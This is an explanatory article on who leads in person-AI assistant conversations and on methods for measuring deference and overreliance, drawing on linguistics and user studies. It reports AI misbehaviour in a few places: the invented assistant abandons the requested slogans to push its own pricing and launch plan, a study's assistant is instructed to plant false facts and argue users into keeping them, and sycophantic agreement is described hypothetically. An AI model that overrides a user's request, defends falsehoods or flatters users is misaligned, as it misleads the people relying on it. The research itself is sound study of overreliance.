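# Who leads in conversations between people and AI assistants: asking and answering, deference, and persuasion

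## What it means to lead a conversation and to defer in one

An AI assistant is a program, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that replies to messages in ordinary language. When a person works with one, either of them can ask questions, answer them, suggest what to do and decide what gets done, and they can swap these roles from one message to the next. Linguists and computer scientists have studied how speakers share control of a conversation since the 1980s, partly to build machines that could hold one. Researchers in a largely separate field study when people follow automated advice and whether they check it first. Both fields are relevant to who leads when a person and an assistant work something out, and to whether the person still judges what the assistant says.

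The following invented conversation has eight turns, each a single message from one party. Nadia, who runs a small online shop, writes (turn 1), "I'm launching a steel lunch box in September. Write me three slogans for it." The assistant asks (turn 2), "Is it for parents, students or office workers?" Nadia replies (turn 3), "Office workers." Instead of writing the slogans, the assistant says (turn 4), "Before the slogans, settle the price. I would charge $45 and sell only through your own website." Nadia answers (turn 5), "Okay, fine," and enters $45 in her shop's system. The assistant continues (turn 6), "Now the date. I would move the launch from September to July." Nadia objects (turn 7), "Why July? Half my customers are on holiday then." The assistant answers (turn 8), "Advertising costs a third less in July, because fewer firms buy it."

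### How the lead passes from one speaker to the other

Initiative is control over where a conversation goes next. A much-used way of locating it comes from Whittaker and Stenton, in *Cues and control in Expert-Client Dialogues* (1988), who transcribed four telephone calls in which clients brought software problems to an expert. They sorted every utterance into one of four types and tied each type to a controller:

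- After an assertion, the speaker has control, unless the assertion answers a question.
- After a command, the speaker has control. "I would charge $45" counts as a command, because its point is to get someone to act.
- After a question, the speaker has control, unless the question directly follows a question or command from the other side.
- After a prompt, such as "okay" or "uh-huh", the listener has control, since the speaker has passed up the chance to say anything.

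If a turn contains several utterances, the last one determines who is leading. The exceptions all exist because a speaker who only supplies what the other has just called for is not directing the conversation. So "Office workers" does not give Nadia the lead, and "Okay, fine" leaves the assistant free to pick the next subject, which it does.

Walker and Whittaker (1990), in *Mixed Initiative in Dialogue*, applied these rules to 1,862 turns from 24 conversations: the four software calls, ten calls to a radio phone-in about money, and ten sessions in which an instructor talked an apprentice through assembling a plastic water pump. Control shifted in three ways. The person in control could give it up with a prompt, or could repeat or sum up what had gone before, which signals to the listener that nothing new is coming. The other person could also take control uninvited, which Walker and Whittaker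 call an interruption even when nobody talks over anybody. Turn 7 is an interruption in this sense, because Nadia supplies a fact that the assistant lacked. In the software calls, one speaker kept control for about eight turns at a time.

The two sides shared control more evenly when each knew something the other needed. In the radio calls, callers had to describe their money problems before the experts could advise them, and the experts controlled only 60% of the turns. In the software calls, the experts controlled 51%. The pump instructor, who knew the whole job in advance, controlled 91%. With only 24 conversations, the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap between the calls and the pump instruction is wide.

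Walker and Whittaker also argued that a listener can take control at any point, so whoever has control has it because the other allows it. A cooperative listener who notices a false statement or a flaw in the plan should interrupt, so not interrupting signals agreement. Nadia's "Okay, fine" signals that she agrees about the $45, but she would have said the same thing whether or not she had looked for a flaw.

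### Control over the talk and control over the plan

A single thread of control is too coarse to describe who leads a conversation. Chu-Carroll and Brown argue this in *Tracking Initiative in Collaborative Dialogue Interactions* (1997) with the example of a student who wants to take a course on language processing to meet a seminar requirement, and who asks an adviser for the lecturer's name. The adviser can give the name. She can instead reply that the student can't take the course because of a missing prerequisite, or she can say that and add that the student should take distributed programming and sit in on the language processing course. In the last two replies the adviser takes the conversation in a direction the student didn't intend, but only in the last does she start making the student's plan.

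Chu-Carroll and Brown therefore separate dialogue initiative, the lead in settling what the two parties are talking about and what they both take to be true, from task initiative, the lead in settling what they will do. A party takes the task initiative by proposing actions. Doing so also takes the dialogue initiative, since a proposal introduces a subject, but a party can take the dialogue initiative without proposing an action. Both labels for Nadia's conversation appear below. When a turn proposes nothing, the task initiative stays with whoever had it.

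| Turn | What happens | Dialogue initiative | Task initiative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nadia requests slogans | Nadia | Nadia |
| 2 | The assistant asks who should buy the box | Assistant | Nadia |
| 3 | Nadia picks office workers | Assistant | Nadia |
| 4 | The assistant proposes a price and a sales channel | Assistant | Assistant |
| 5 | Nadia agrees | Assistant | Assistant |
| 6 | The assistant proposes July | Assistant | Assistant |
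| 7 | Nadia questions July and objects | Nadia | Assistant |
| 8 | The assistant gives its reason | Nadia | Assistant |

Before turn 4, the assistant steers the conversation to serve Nadia's request. From turn 4 on, it follows a plan of its own and stops working on the slogans. In turn 7 Nadia regains control of the conversation but not of the plan, much like the adviser who points out the missing prerequisite and stops there. To take back the plan, she would have to propose something, such as keeping September and returning to the slogans.

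The label for turn 2 is open to dispute. Under Whittaker and Stenton's rules, a question that directly follows a request clarifies it, and control stays with the person who made the request. Chu-Carroll and Brown, however, say a listener can take over the conversation to clear up an unclear proposal, and *Mixed-Initiative Interaction = Mixed Computation* also counts a system that asks for clarification as having the initiative. The labels above follow this second view.

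Trained readers disagree over such cases too. Chu-Carroll and Brown labelled 1,042 turns of dialogues in which two parties, a "manager" and a "system", planned how to move trains and freight. In about a quarter of the turns, one party led the conversation (dialogue initiative) while the other, nearly always the manager, led the planning (task initiative). Three coders then independently labelled a tenth of the dialogues. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.69 for dialogue initiative and 0.57 for task initiative. By the convention that Chu-Carroll and Brown cite, 0.69 allows tentative conclusions, but 0.57 is too low to count as reliable. They add that the statistic works poorly when one party holds the task initiative almost throughout, as the manager did here.

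### Asking is not the same as leading

The number of questions each speaker asks is some indication of who leads a conversation. A question sets up the expectation of a relevant answer, and *An Analysis of Mixed Initiative and Collaboration in Information-Seeking Dialogues* (Vakulenko, Kanoulas and de Rijke, 2020) therefore treats it as an explicit attempt to control the direction of the conversation. The person asking clearly leads in a job interview. *Effective Social Chatbot Strategies for Increasing User Initiative* (Hardy, Paranjape and Manning, 2021) contrasts the interviewer, who sets every topic while the candidate follows, with two guests at a cocktail party, who take turns directing the conversation.

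But a client can lead without asking anything. The command "Write me three slogans" settles what the other party is to do next. A speaker can also give the lead away by asking a question. One of Chu-Carroll and Brown's examples is "Any suggestions?", which invites the other party to take over both the talk and the plan. They distinguish questions of fact ("How far is it from Bath to Corning?") from questions that call for a judgement of a plan. In their train dialogues, the lead in the talk stayed with the asker after 98 of 129 questions of fact, but passed to the other party after 28 of 35 questions about the merits of a plan. Nadia's "Why July?" could also have passed the lead to the assistant, if it had answered with a long comparison of the two months and a new proposal. Its one-sentence answer leaves her in charge of the subject.

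Answers vary as much in how far they steer a conversation. Hardy and colleagues note that "I love dogs" steers very little as an answer to "What's your favorite animal?" and much more as an answer to "What would you like to talk about?" They grade a user's initiative by how far the user changes the path of the conversation. The lowest grade, "none," goes to a user who merely chooses between options the chatbot has offered, so Nadia's "Office workers" would get that grade.

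Her answer is still her own, because nobody suggested office workers over parents and she judged her market herself. Suppose the assistant had gone on to ask about colour, packaging and delivery times, and Nadia had answered each question from her own knowledge. She would have made every decision, but the assistant would still have led her, because it would have chosen what she made decisions about. The cost of making a box would have come up only if she raised it. In the opposite case, a user who asks ten questions and pastes each reply into a document leads the whole conversation but leaves all the judgement to the assistant.

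For the same reason, labels for what a turn does cannot replace labels for who leads. In *Personalized AI Scaffolds Synergistic Multi-Turn Collaboration in Creative Work*, Kelley, De Cremer and Riedl (2025) sort the turns of people and assistants into two kinds. An act turn delivers what the other party asked for, answers their question, or requests a specific output. A coordinate turn steers the work with a follow-up request or a question about strategy. Under this scheme, turns 1 and 3 are both act turns, though Nadia leads in turn 1 and follows in turn 3.

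### Deferring, relying and trusting

A person defers when they adopt the assistant's answer or proposal in place of their own judgement, as Nadia does with the price. Reliance is broader and includes any case of acting on the assistant's advice. If Nadia had compared $45 with her costs and her competitors' prices before entering it, she would have relied on the assistant without deferring to it.

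Whether deference counts as overreliance also depends on the advice itself. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) gives the common definition of overreliance as adopting a system's output when it is wrong, or delegating to the system when one should not. Its example is a programmer who accepts generated code with security holes despite having the expertise to do otherwise. Suppose a lunch box costs Nadia $48 to make and post. She knows that figure and the assistant never asked for it, so entering $45 as the price is overreliance of this kind. If the box costs her $20, the price may be sensible, even though she has given it no more thought. Judging overreliance therefore requires a right answer to compare with, and many decisions in a product launch have none. Ibrahim and colleagues make the same point about life choices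 and creative and ethical decisions, where overreliance is harder to detect and, they argue, may matter more.

The opposite failure, rejecting correct advice, is under-reliance. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experimental papers, Raees and Papangelis (2026) adopt a definition of appropriate reliance that requires people to tell correct advice from incorrect and act on the difference. Someone who always follows a very accurate system will do well, but by this definition they are only complying. Raees and Papangelis also note that a person's agreement with a system reveals little unless we know what they would have decided without it.

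Trust is a state of mind, and people can act against it. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party, and reliance as whether people act on that party's advice. A user short of time may follow an assistant she distrusts. A user's statement that she trusts an assistant is therefore poor evidence of what she does with its advice. Philosophers have also doubted whether "trust" is the right word here. According to *Healthy Distrust in AI systems* (2025), there is broad agreement that people rely on artefacts as much as on other people, but no such agreement that people can trust artefacts. The usual objection is that a device takes no part in the moral life people share.

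### Being persuaded and accepting uncritically

The conversation ends with the assistant's case for July, and Nadia could reply in several ways in her ninth turn. She might write, "Advertising is my biggest cost, so a third off is worth more than the sales I'd lose. July, then." In that case the assistant has persuaded her, and she has appraised its reason against something she knows. Or she might write, "Okay, July." That is uncritical acceptance, which means adopting an answer without engaging with its content. A bare "No, September" would be independent but no more critical, because critical appraisal means judging the content with reasons, and it can lead her to use the answer or reject it.

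Persuasion is a change of mind, and it can happen under close scrutiny, since good reasons ought to move people who examine them. Acceptance is something a person does, and it does not require a change of mind. Nadia may type "Okay, July" because she is tired of the subject, while still thinking September is better. Persuasiveness is how far a message moves people towards its claim, whether or not the claim is true. The assistant's "a third less" could persuade Nadia even if the assistant made it up.

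Scrutiny can also weaken when the assistant agrees with the user. If the assistant had answered Nadia's objection by saying September was ideal after all, just to please her, that would have been sycophancy, which means agreeing with a user at the expense of accuracy. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* cites earlier research in which agreeing with an AI's conclusion could make people examine its reasoning less. Nadia would then have led the conversation and won her point without anyone testing it.

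It is not obvious in advance whether the party that leads determines how much the user defers. A user who sets the agenda has presumably thought about what matters and may be readier to object, but she may also accept whatever comes back, like the user with ten questions. It is also unclear whether people scrutinise more persuasive answers less. Such answers might contain better reasons, which hold up when people check them, or they might be smooth enough that people stop checking. Kelley and colleagues faced both questions when they gave some participants a personalised assistant, one supplied with a profile of its user. The pattern of asking and answering changed, and they had to find out whether these participants were collaborating better or just deferring to a more persuasive machine.

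## How deference and critical appraisal are measured

Researchers can measure whether a user defers to an assistant by comparing her decisions with its answers, reading her replies, or recording what she does with its text. These methods sometimes give different results. A user may argue with the assistant at length and still hand in its wrong answer, or type only "okay" after spending ten minutes checking.

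### Following right and wrong answers

The oldest measures assume a simple exchange in which an adviser gives advice and a "judge" decides what to do with it. Ibrahim and colleagues trace these measures to studies of human advice. They report that research with AI as the adviser surged around 2020, mostly with programs that choose one label from a short list. For instance, a program might label a hotel review genuine or fake, and the judge then accepts or rejects the label.

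The basic measure in studies of deference is the follow rate, the share of cases in which the user adopts the assistant's answer. It should be calculated separately for right and wrong answers, because a single figure mixes sensible agreement with mistakes. Suppose an assistant answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 70 right. A user follows 63 of the 70 right answers and 24 of the 30 wrong ones. The user's follow rate is 90% for right answers and 80% for wrong ones, and the second figure measures overreliance.

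Lower overreliance is not always better. Someone who rejects every answer has an overreliance of 0% but also rejects the 70 correct answers. Ben overrelies less than Omar, but he follows 70% of the correct answers and 70% of the wrong ones, as he would on average if he chose at random which 70% to follow.

Psychologists use signal detection theory to study how well people pick out faint signals from noise. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applies it to AI advice, where it gives separate measures of how well users tell good answers from bad and how readily they agree in general. Each answer leaves the user with some impression of how sound it is. Right answers make a better impression on average, but the two kinds overlap, and the user accepts any answer whose impression is above a personal cut-off. Sensitivity (d′) is the distance between the average impressions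 that right and wrong answers make, and bias (c) describes where the cut-off lies.

d′ = z(follow rate when right) − z(follow rate when wrong)

c = −½ × [z(follow rate when right) + z(follow rate when wrong)]

The function z turns a rate into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is 0.84 and z(90%) is 1.28. Omar's d′ is therefore 1.28 − 0.84, or about 0.44. His c is about −1.06, and the minus sign means he leans towards accepting. Ben's d′ is 0. The table also includes Clara, who follows as many right answers as Omar but far fewer wrong ones.

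| User | Follows when right | Follows when wrong | d′ | c | Final answers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omar | 63 of 70 (90%) | 24 of 30 (80%) | 0.44 | −1.06 | 69 |
| Ben | 49 of 70 (70%) | 21 of 30 (70%) | 0 | −0.52 | 58 |
| Clara | 63 of 70 (90%) | 9 of 30 (30%) | 1.81 | −0.38 | 84 |

The last column applies only to yes-or-no questions, where rejecting a wrong answer gives the right one. Omar's sensitivity is above zero, but he finishes with 69 right answers, one fewer than if he had accepted every answer the assistant gave.

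The formula fails for a user who follows all or none of the right answers, or all or none of the wrong ones, because z is infinite at 0% and 100%. A standard correction is to add 0.5 to the number of answers followed and 1 to the number given, as in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), an experiment on telling AI teammates from human ones. Omar's d′ stays at 0.44 after the correction. But a user who followed all 100 answers without judging any of them would get a d′ of about 0.31, because the assistant gave more right answers than wrong ones. A small positive d′ from a very compliant user may therefore reflect only this imbalance.

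Data from real decisions show that bias matters as well as sensitivity. Berger and colleagues pooled ten datasets with over 41,000 judgements, by people ranging from dermatologists examining skin lesions to lay people rating news headlines. When the AI contradicted their own view, people adopted its answer in 34% of the cases where it was right and 20% of the cases where it was wrong. Those pooled rates give a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about +0.63. These people were about as poor as Omar at telling good advice from bad, but they erred towards keeping their own answers.

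To work out what this does to accuracy, Berger and colleagues add up the ways in which an advised person can end up right. Both parties may be right from the start. The person may be right and reject wrong advice, or be wrong and accept right advice. With *p* for the person's accuracy alone, *a* for the AI's, and *H* and *F* for the follow rates on right and wrong advice when the two disagree:

accuracy = *p* × *a* + *p* × (1 − *a*) × (1 − *F*) + (1 − *p*) × *a* × *H*

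In one of the ten datasets, people had to spot fake hotel reviews. They were right 51% of the time alone, and the AI was right 87% of the time. At the pooled rates of 34% and 20%, the formula gives a final accuracy of about 64%. At Omar's 90% and 80%, it gives about 84%, with almost the same sensitivity. The formula assumes that the person and the AI make errors independently, which may not be true in practice. Even so, a person who agrees readily can benefit when the adviser is much more accurate than they are, although agreeing as readily with a poor adviser would be reckless.

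### Counting only changes of mind

Berger and colleagues count only disagreements. Omar's 63 right answers, by contrast, may include 50 that he would have given anyway. To isolate the assistant's influence, researchers ask for the user's own answer first and then count how often she changes it to match the advice, a measure that Ibrahim and colleagues list as the "switch fraction". If the answers are numbers, she can also move part of the way, and the weight of advice measures how far:

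weight of advice = (final answer − initial answer) / (advice − initial answer)

A user who first estimates 100, receives the advice 200 and settles on 180 has moved 80 of the 100 points, a weight of 0.8. A weight of 0 means that she ignored the advice, and 1 means that she adopted it fully. The measure is undefined when the advice equals her first estimate, and it doesn't reflect whether the advice was accurate. Moving to 180 improves her answer if the true figure is 190 but makes it much worse if the true figure is 110. Averages can also mislead, since the mean is 0.5 both when half of a group copies the advice and the other half ignores it, and when everyone moves halfway toward it.

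Nadia, the shop owner with the steel lunch box, named no price before the assistant proposed $45, so researchers can't calculate her weight of advice. They could have made her write down a price first, but then she would have had to think about it before hearing the proposal, and her "Okay, fine" suggests that she skipped this step.

Ibrahim and colleagues argue that all these measures are also hard to apply to conversations. Users of chat assistants rarely face a single decision point. An early suggestion can shape what a user asks ten messages later, and one reply can contain a sound argument, a false figure and a matter of taste. In their example, a user agrees with the assistant's argument but does not follow its recommendation. A follow rate counts her as independent, although the argument may have changed how she thinks about the problem.

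### Planting errors in open-ended work

Researchers can measure overreliance in longer tasks by planting errors in the assistant's replies and looking for them in the finished work. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did this in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* with 77 people recruited from two universities (average age 22). The researchers instructed the assistant, which ran on GPT-4, to state false information and defend it if anyone objected. Participants had 15 minutes for each task.

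In one task, participants summarised a 700-word science article with the help of an assistant whose version contained 11 altered details. One of these changed what sneezing flushes out from particulates to cells. In another task, they planned a trip to Copenhagen with an assistant that introduced 20 errors, such as wrong ticket prices and sights that are not in the city. Overreliance was the share of planted errors that remained in the work participants handed in, so a summary with 4 of the 11 errors scored 0.36. This measure does not require a single correct way to write a summary, but it favours brevity, because a three-sentence summary has little room for errors whether or not the participant checked anything.

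The remaining task was to rank 15 items by their usefulness for surviving on the moon or in a desert. The assistant gave a plausible but wrong ranking. Participants ranked items both with and without its help, and a deviation score S measured how far each ranking lay from that of experts:

overreliance = [(S with assistant − S without assistant) − min] / (max − min)

Here min and max are the smallest and largest differences among the participants. A score of 0 therefore goes to whoever the assistant harmed least, who may still have followed it on several items. The score ranks the participants but does not show how much any of them overrelied in absolute terms.

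### Grading what the user writes back

The end result does not show how the user reached it. In their marketing experiment, Kelley and colleagues had a language model grade each user message by the stance it takes towards the assistant's previous message. Their supplement prints the grading instructions in full. The scale has five levels, shown here with invented replies to the assistant's claim that advertising is a third cheaper in July.

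| Level | What the user does | Invented reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Uncritical acceptance | Approves or moves on without evaluating anything | "Sounds good. What's next?" |
| 2. Passive direction | Gives a new instruction or preference without judging what came before | "Now write the slogans." |
| 3. Selective engagement | Picks out specific content and accepts, rejects or changes it | "I like the saving, but not the date." |
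| 4. Substantive evaluation | Gives reasons for the judgement | "I'd lose more in sales than I'd save, with half my customers away." |
| 5. Critical reframing | Challenges the assumptions or the whole approach | "You're assuming I need adverts. My customers come through friends, so plan around them." |

A message is rated level 1 if the user could have sent exactly the same message whatever the assistant had said. For example, "Perfect, thanks so much, this is really helpful" could follow almost any reply. Length and style do not count, so a few words that identify a specific flaw score higher than a paragraph of praise followed by the next request. When two neighbouring levels both seem to fit, the model is instructed to choose the lower one.

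Nadia's first turn gets no grade because she has nothing to appraise yet. "Office workers" (turn 3) scores 2 because it states a preference without evaluating anything. "Okay, fine" (turn 5) is a clear 1. "Why July? Half my customers are on holiday then" (turn 7) scores 4 because it gives a reason against a specific proposal. It isn't a 5 because it questions only the date, not the assistant's approach to the launch. The average of 2.3 doesn't show that she accepted the price without question but challenged the date.

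Her possible ninth turns are harder to grade. The reply in which she weighs cheaper advertising against lost sales is rightly a 4, even though she accepts the proposal. Taken literally, "Okay, July" fails the level 1 test, because she would not have written "July" if the assistant had proposed May. But she would have written "Okay, May", and the signals listed for level 1 include phrases like "let's go with that". "No, September" could be a 3 because it rejects a specific proposal, or a 2 because it states little more than a preference. It gets a 2 under the rule for doubtful cases.

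### What a transcript can hide

A user's grade depends partly on what the assistant has just done. When the assistant asks who will buy the lunch box, it has given the user nothing to evaluate, and a short, sensible answer gets a 2. Under the instructions, any message that adds substantial new ideas or knowledge beyond the assistant's output gets at least a 3, so a detailed account of Nadia's customers would probably earn a 3 even if it didn't evaluate anything the assistant had said. Equally careful users may therefore get different grades if their assistants differ in how often they ask questions.

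Using a language model to code replies adds further uncertainty. The model receives only one assistant message and one reply, so it cannot account for a doubt the user raised three turns earlier. The human check that Kelley and colleagues describe was for a different task, rating the quality of the finished campaigns. Rankings by 200 professionals and by a model correlated at 0.72 on a sample of 100 campaigns (1 would be perfect agreement). This is weak evidence that a model can tell a level 2 reply from a level 3 reply.

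In their campaign ratings, eight models largely agreed on which campaigns were better, but one small model gave a median of 8 out of 10 where a larger one gave 4. If grades for appraisal behave the same way, comparisons between groups graded by one model can be sound, but a user average such as 2.3 depends on which model did the grading. Agreement between models also doesn't prove they are right, since they may all miss the same things.

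Users can also check an answer without saying so. Nadia's "Okay, fine" would get a 1 even if she had first compared the $45 with her costs.

Good answers cause the same problem. Clara rejects most wrong answers and Omar accepts most of them, but either could reply "Yes, thanks" to a correct one. An expert who recognises a sound answer at once has no reason to explain why it is right. Without independent evidence of whether the answers were right, a researcher cannot tell whether a run of 1s came from a careless user or from a competent one with a good assistant.

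Randomly assigning users to assistants partly solves this problem. If both groups are equally likely to check answers elsewhere, their hidden checks roughly cancel out when the groups are compared. But if one assistant gives better answers, its users have better grounds for a plain "yes", and their lower appraisal grades would not indicate deference. Noisy grades also make a real difference harder to detect, so finding no difference in appraisal does not show that the groups were equally critical.

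### What people keep of the assistant's text

Researchers can compare the assistant's text with the final product instead of analyzing the conversation. Ibrahim and colleagues propose using edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into the other. They propose dividing this number by the length so that short and long texts are comparable. They also propose comparing the meanings of sentences and paragraphs, using software that represents meaning as lists of numbers.

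Counting only how many of the assistant's words a user keeps can give a misleading measure of deference. If Nadia changes "Launch in July at $45" to "Launch in September at $45", she replaces one word in five and rejects the assistant's main proposal. She could also rewrite every sentence of a plan but keep its price, date and sales channel. If she dictates her ideas and the assistant tidies them up, the final text is nearly identical to the assistant's draft even though the ideas are hers.

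Kelley and colleagues compared participants' final campaigns with the versions their assistants suggested. About 80.5% of the words differed for participants with the generic assistant, compared with 64.5% for those whose assistant had a profile of them. This gap is consistent with more deference in the second group, but also with Kelley and colleagues' own explanation, which is that the generic assistant gave less complete drafts and asked more follow-up questions, leaving its users more to write.

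### Signs of overreliance in clicks and keystrokes

The planted errors gave Liu and colleagues a score for each participant on each task. They wanted to know what people with high scores do differently while they work. A browser extension recorded clicks, scrolling, keystrokes, copying, pasting, deletions and pauses of more than three seconds. The researchers cut each session into overlapping windows of 10 to 60 seconds, used a neural network to compress each window into a short list of numbers, and grouped similar windows. They found 154 groups and kept the 54 whose average overreliance also held for data they had set aside. In 18 of those, overreliance was clearly high or low. Liu and colleagues then read typical sequences from these groups and described five patterns:

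- **Copying.** When planning the trip, participants with high overreliance copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, and left the text as it was. Those with low overreliance did so one to three times and sometimes edited what they had pasted.
- **Reading the task first.** In the summary and the trip planning, some participants began by scrolling slowly through the task page. This pattern never appeared in a group with high overreliance.
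- **Going back to the answer.** In the ranking task, participants with high overreliance switched between the assistant's answer and their own list three or four times in ten seconds, placing one item at a time. Those with low overreliance read the answer and then placed a series of items on their own.
- **Editing.** In the summary, high overreliance went with fast scrolling to an obvious spot and pasting a long block. Low overreliance went with placing the cursor at a particular point and changing the wording there.
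- **Hesitating.** Nine participants in the ranking task stopped for a long time and then typed and deleted text in the chat. This pattern occurred only with high overreliance.

The result for hesitation is surprising because these participants seem to have noticed a problem. One of their messages, "But there is no air on the moon?", uses a fact to challenge the assistant's ranking and would probably get a 4 on the appraisal scale. One participant reported discussing the disagreement with the assistant until it "convinced" them. A participant can therefore appear critical in the transcript and still end up with the planted error. Liu and colleagues suggest that these people sensed something was wrong but did not check it with another source. They asked the assistant instead, which had instructions to defend its mistakes.

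The patterns are correlations, and each appeared in only one or two of the three tasks. Participants were told to use the assistant, and the researchers set the time limits so that they would need it, so rapid pasting may have been a sensible way to finish. The researchers also gave every window its participant's score for the whole task, so half a minute of careful editing by someone who kept many errors counted as behaviour with high overreliance. They inferred what participants were thinking from what they wrote afterwards, because in pilot tests, asking people to think aloud either silenced them or added to their mental load. Liu and colleagues consider the data too limited to build a model that predicts overreliance.

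### Doubting, checking and relying

The participants who hesitated doubted the answer but relied on it without checking another source. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, argue that researchers should measure doubt, checking and reliance separately. They define scepticism as recognising that a response may be wrong or need checking, and verification as comparing it with another source. They also separate attempted from successful verification, because a user can look something up and still miss the error.

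Research so far has concentrated on the last step, reliance. All 18 studies in Blanchard and colleagues' table examine it, while six examine verification and only two examine scepticism. In many of them, researchers add a warning or a source link, see that people follow fewer wrong answers, and infer that the users became more sceptical or checked more. Blanchard and colleagues note that few studies observed either directly. They also don't accept satisfaction or confidence as a substitute. In one experiment, people enjoyed searching with a language model more than with a conventional search engine, even when it led them to less accurate decisions.

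Logs of visits to other sources would fill some of this gap. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend tracking clicks on sources and follow-up questions alongside reliance, and plotting how often people follow answers against how often those answers are right. Both would help distinguish Clara from Omar. But a click does not show that the user read the source, and a log of one browser window does not record that she phoned a colleague or already knew a figure.

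For tasks without right answers, Ibrahim and colleagues propose judging reliance by its results. People would overrely if they relied on the assistant and failed to reach their goal, which could be assessed days or weeks later if necessary. This definition could cover career advice or a product launch, but it makes the measure depend partly on luck. If Nadia weighs the case for July carefully, accepts it, and then loses most of her sales to a postal strike, she has overrelied by this definition. Luck evens out over hundreds of similar decisions, but it can't in a single launch like hers.

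## Who asks and who answers in real conversations

Logs of conversations with deployed assistants show what people do when no researcher has set them a task. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, used such logs to study how much control people keep over the work they bring to an assistant. They analysed 249,834 conversations that Anthropic drew at random from traffic on Claude.ai, its consumer website, between 25 April and 9 May 2026.

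The Stanford University researchers never saw the conversations. They wrote questions, such as how the user treats the assistant's output, and gave most of them a fixed set of possible answers. A language model inside Clio, Anthropic's tool for studying usage without exposing individual users, answered the questions for every conversation. Anthropic then gave the researchers only totals for groups of similar conversations.

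### What "human-led" means

One of the questions places each conversation on the Human Agency Scale, which some of the same researchers devised in 2025 for a study of work AI agents could take over or support. The right-hand column below paraphrases the criteria the coding model received.

| Level | Name | Criterion |
|---|---|---|
| H1 | AI acts alone | The AI handles the whole task |
| H2 | Minimal human input | The AI needs very little from the person to do its best |
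| H3 | Equal partnership | The two together do better than either would alone |
| H4 | Human leads, AI assists | The AI needs the person's input to complete the task |
| H5 | Complete human control | The AI cannot function unless the person is involved throughout |

The model put 72% of conversations at H4 and 18.2% at H1 or H2, the two levels Shao and colleagues call AI-autonomous. The autonomous share was highest when people wanted a document in a set format, at 58.7% for slide presentations, 53.3% for converting files and 42.9% for spreadsheets. It was only 4.9% for personal medical guidance and 4.2% for fixing household electronics. Nearly every kind of task had conversations at all levels, so people with the same kind of task varied widely in how much they left to the assistant.

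Shao and colleagues conclude that users mostly direct the assistant as a tool and keep ownership of the work. The H4 criterion doesn't support such a strong reading, because it covers whether the assistant needed the person's input, not who decided what to do. An assistant can't give medical guidance until the user describes the symptoms, and it can't restart anyone's router. But a patient also supplies all the symptoms while the doctor runs the consultation, and Walker and Whittaker's apprentice put the water pump together while the instructor led. The modern equivalent of the water pump conversation is probably one about household electronics, a topic that ranks among the most human-led in the Claude.ai data.

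Nadia's conversation about the lunch box would probably count as H4 too, because the assistant needed her to say who would buy the box and to agree to a price, even though it held the task initiative from turn 4 onwards. So the 72% is better read as the share of conversations in which the person contributed something essential. The share in which users held the task initiative could be much lower.

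The labels are also uncertain. For each question, the researchers hand-labelled ten conversations from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with OpenAI's models. A small Claude model at first agreed with them 56% of the time, and they rewrote its instructions until it agreed on every sampled conversation. That agreement may overstate the model's accuracy, because they fitted the instructions to the same ten conversations. Even on ten new conversations, a model that is right only three times out of four would have about a 6% chance of labelling all ten correctly. The researchers could not check any label against a Claude.ai conversation. An error of a few points would hardly matter to a figure as large as 72%, but the model could have inflated that figure considerably if it tended to label unclear cases H4.

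### The user sets the goal and the assistant fills in the rest

Users in the same conversations often left the details and the steps to the assistant. Shao and colleagues had the model rate the precision of each user's requests from 1 (a vague, high-level goal) to 6 (precise, with explicit criteria for success). The most common rating was 2 and the average was 2.74. On a similar scale for breaking work into steps, 41% of conversations got the lowest rating, meaning the user asked for the entire result at once. Shao and colleagues infer that most users think of the assistant as something to delegate to and don't manage it step by step.

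A conversation can be both all-at-once and human-led, so this doesn't contradict the finding that 72% of conversations are human-led. The published totals don't show how many were both, but because the two shares add up to more than 100%, at least 11% of all conversations must have been. If the two traits were independent, the figure would be about 29%.

Suppose Nadia had opened with "Plan the launch of my lunch box" and supplied details as the assistant asked for them. She would have set the goal, and the coding model could reasonably have chosen H4. But the assistant would still have picked the price, the month, the sales channel and the order of work, as well as which of these to present as decisions and which to include in the plan without comment. A user can object to a price of $45 when she sees it as a proposal, but she is less likely to notice that the plan has no budget for returns.

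People take more care when more is at stake, up to a point. The model sorted tasks into four tiers: ephemeral (private and easily undone), operational (moderate stakes, mostly internal), consequential (affecting outsiders or hard to undo) and high-stakes (irreversible, or with major public, financial or legal effects). About a third of conversations involved no task with clear stakes. Of the rest, 44% were consequential and 12% high-stakes. The average conversation grew from 6.5 turns in the ephemeral tier to 12.4 in the high-stakes tier, and requests became about a fifth more precise. Users broke consequential tasks into more steps than ephemeral ones, but used slightly fewer steps for high-stakes tasks than for consequential ones. For example, a person drafting a contract seems to describe it more precisely but still ask for the whole contract at once.

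Assistants respond differently to vague requests depending on how users phrase them. Baek, Lee and Shin (2026), in *How You Ask Shapes What You Get*, collected 16,447 opening messages in which people asked an assistant to help them decide something, such as which laptop to buy. In the largest dataset, about one message in six was long but uninformative, with a lot of background around an unclear request. The assistants gave these users shorter, vaguer answers with fewer concrete recommendations, and did not ask them what they wanted. They did ask clarifying questions in response to another group of messages that were just as underspecified. The difference held among messages of similar length and on similar topics, and two human readers reproduced it. Baek and colleagues looked only at the first exchange, so some of the assistants may have asked later, but at that point neither the user nor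 the assistant had taken charge of the decision.

### What users do with the answer

Shao and colleagues also had the model classify how each user mainly treated the assistant's output. In "direct use", the user appears to take the output as it is. Users who ask for explanations or more detail count as trying to "understand" it, those who substantially rework it for their own situation "adapt" it, and those who take a critical stance and ask for particular changes "critique" it. The last category is for users who reject it.

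People used the assistant's output directly in 21% of ephemeral tasks but only 13% of high-stakes ones. In every tier they most often adapted it, doing so in 46% of ephemeral tasks, 49% of operational ones, 60% of consequential ones and 52% of high-stakes ones. They never rejected it outright in more than 2% of tasks in any tier. People therefore seldom use an assistant's first draft unchanged for serious work.

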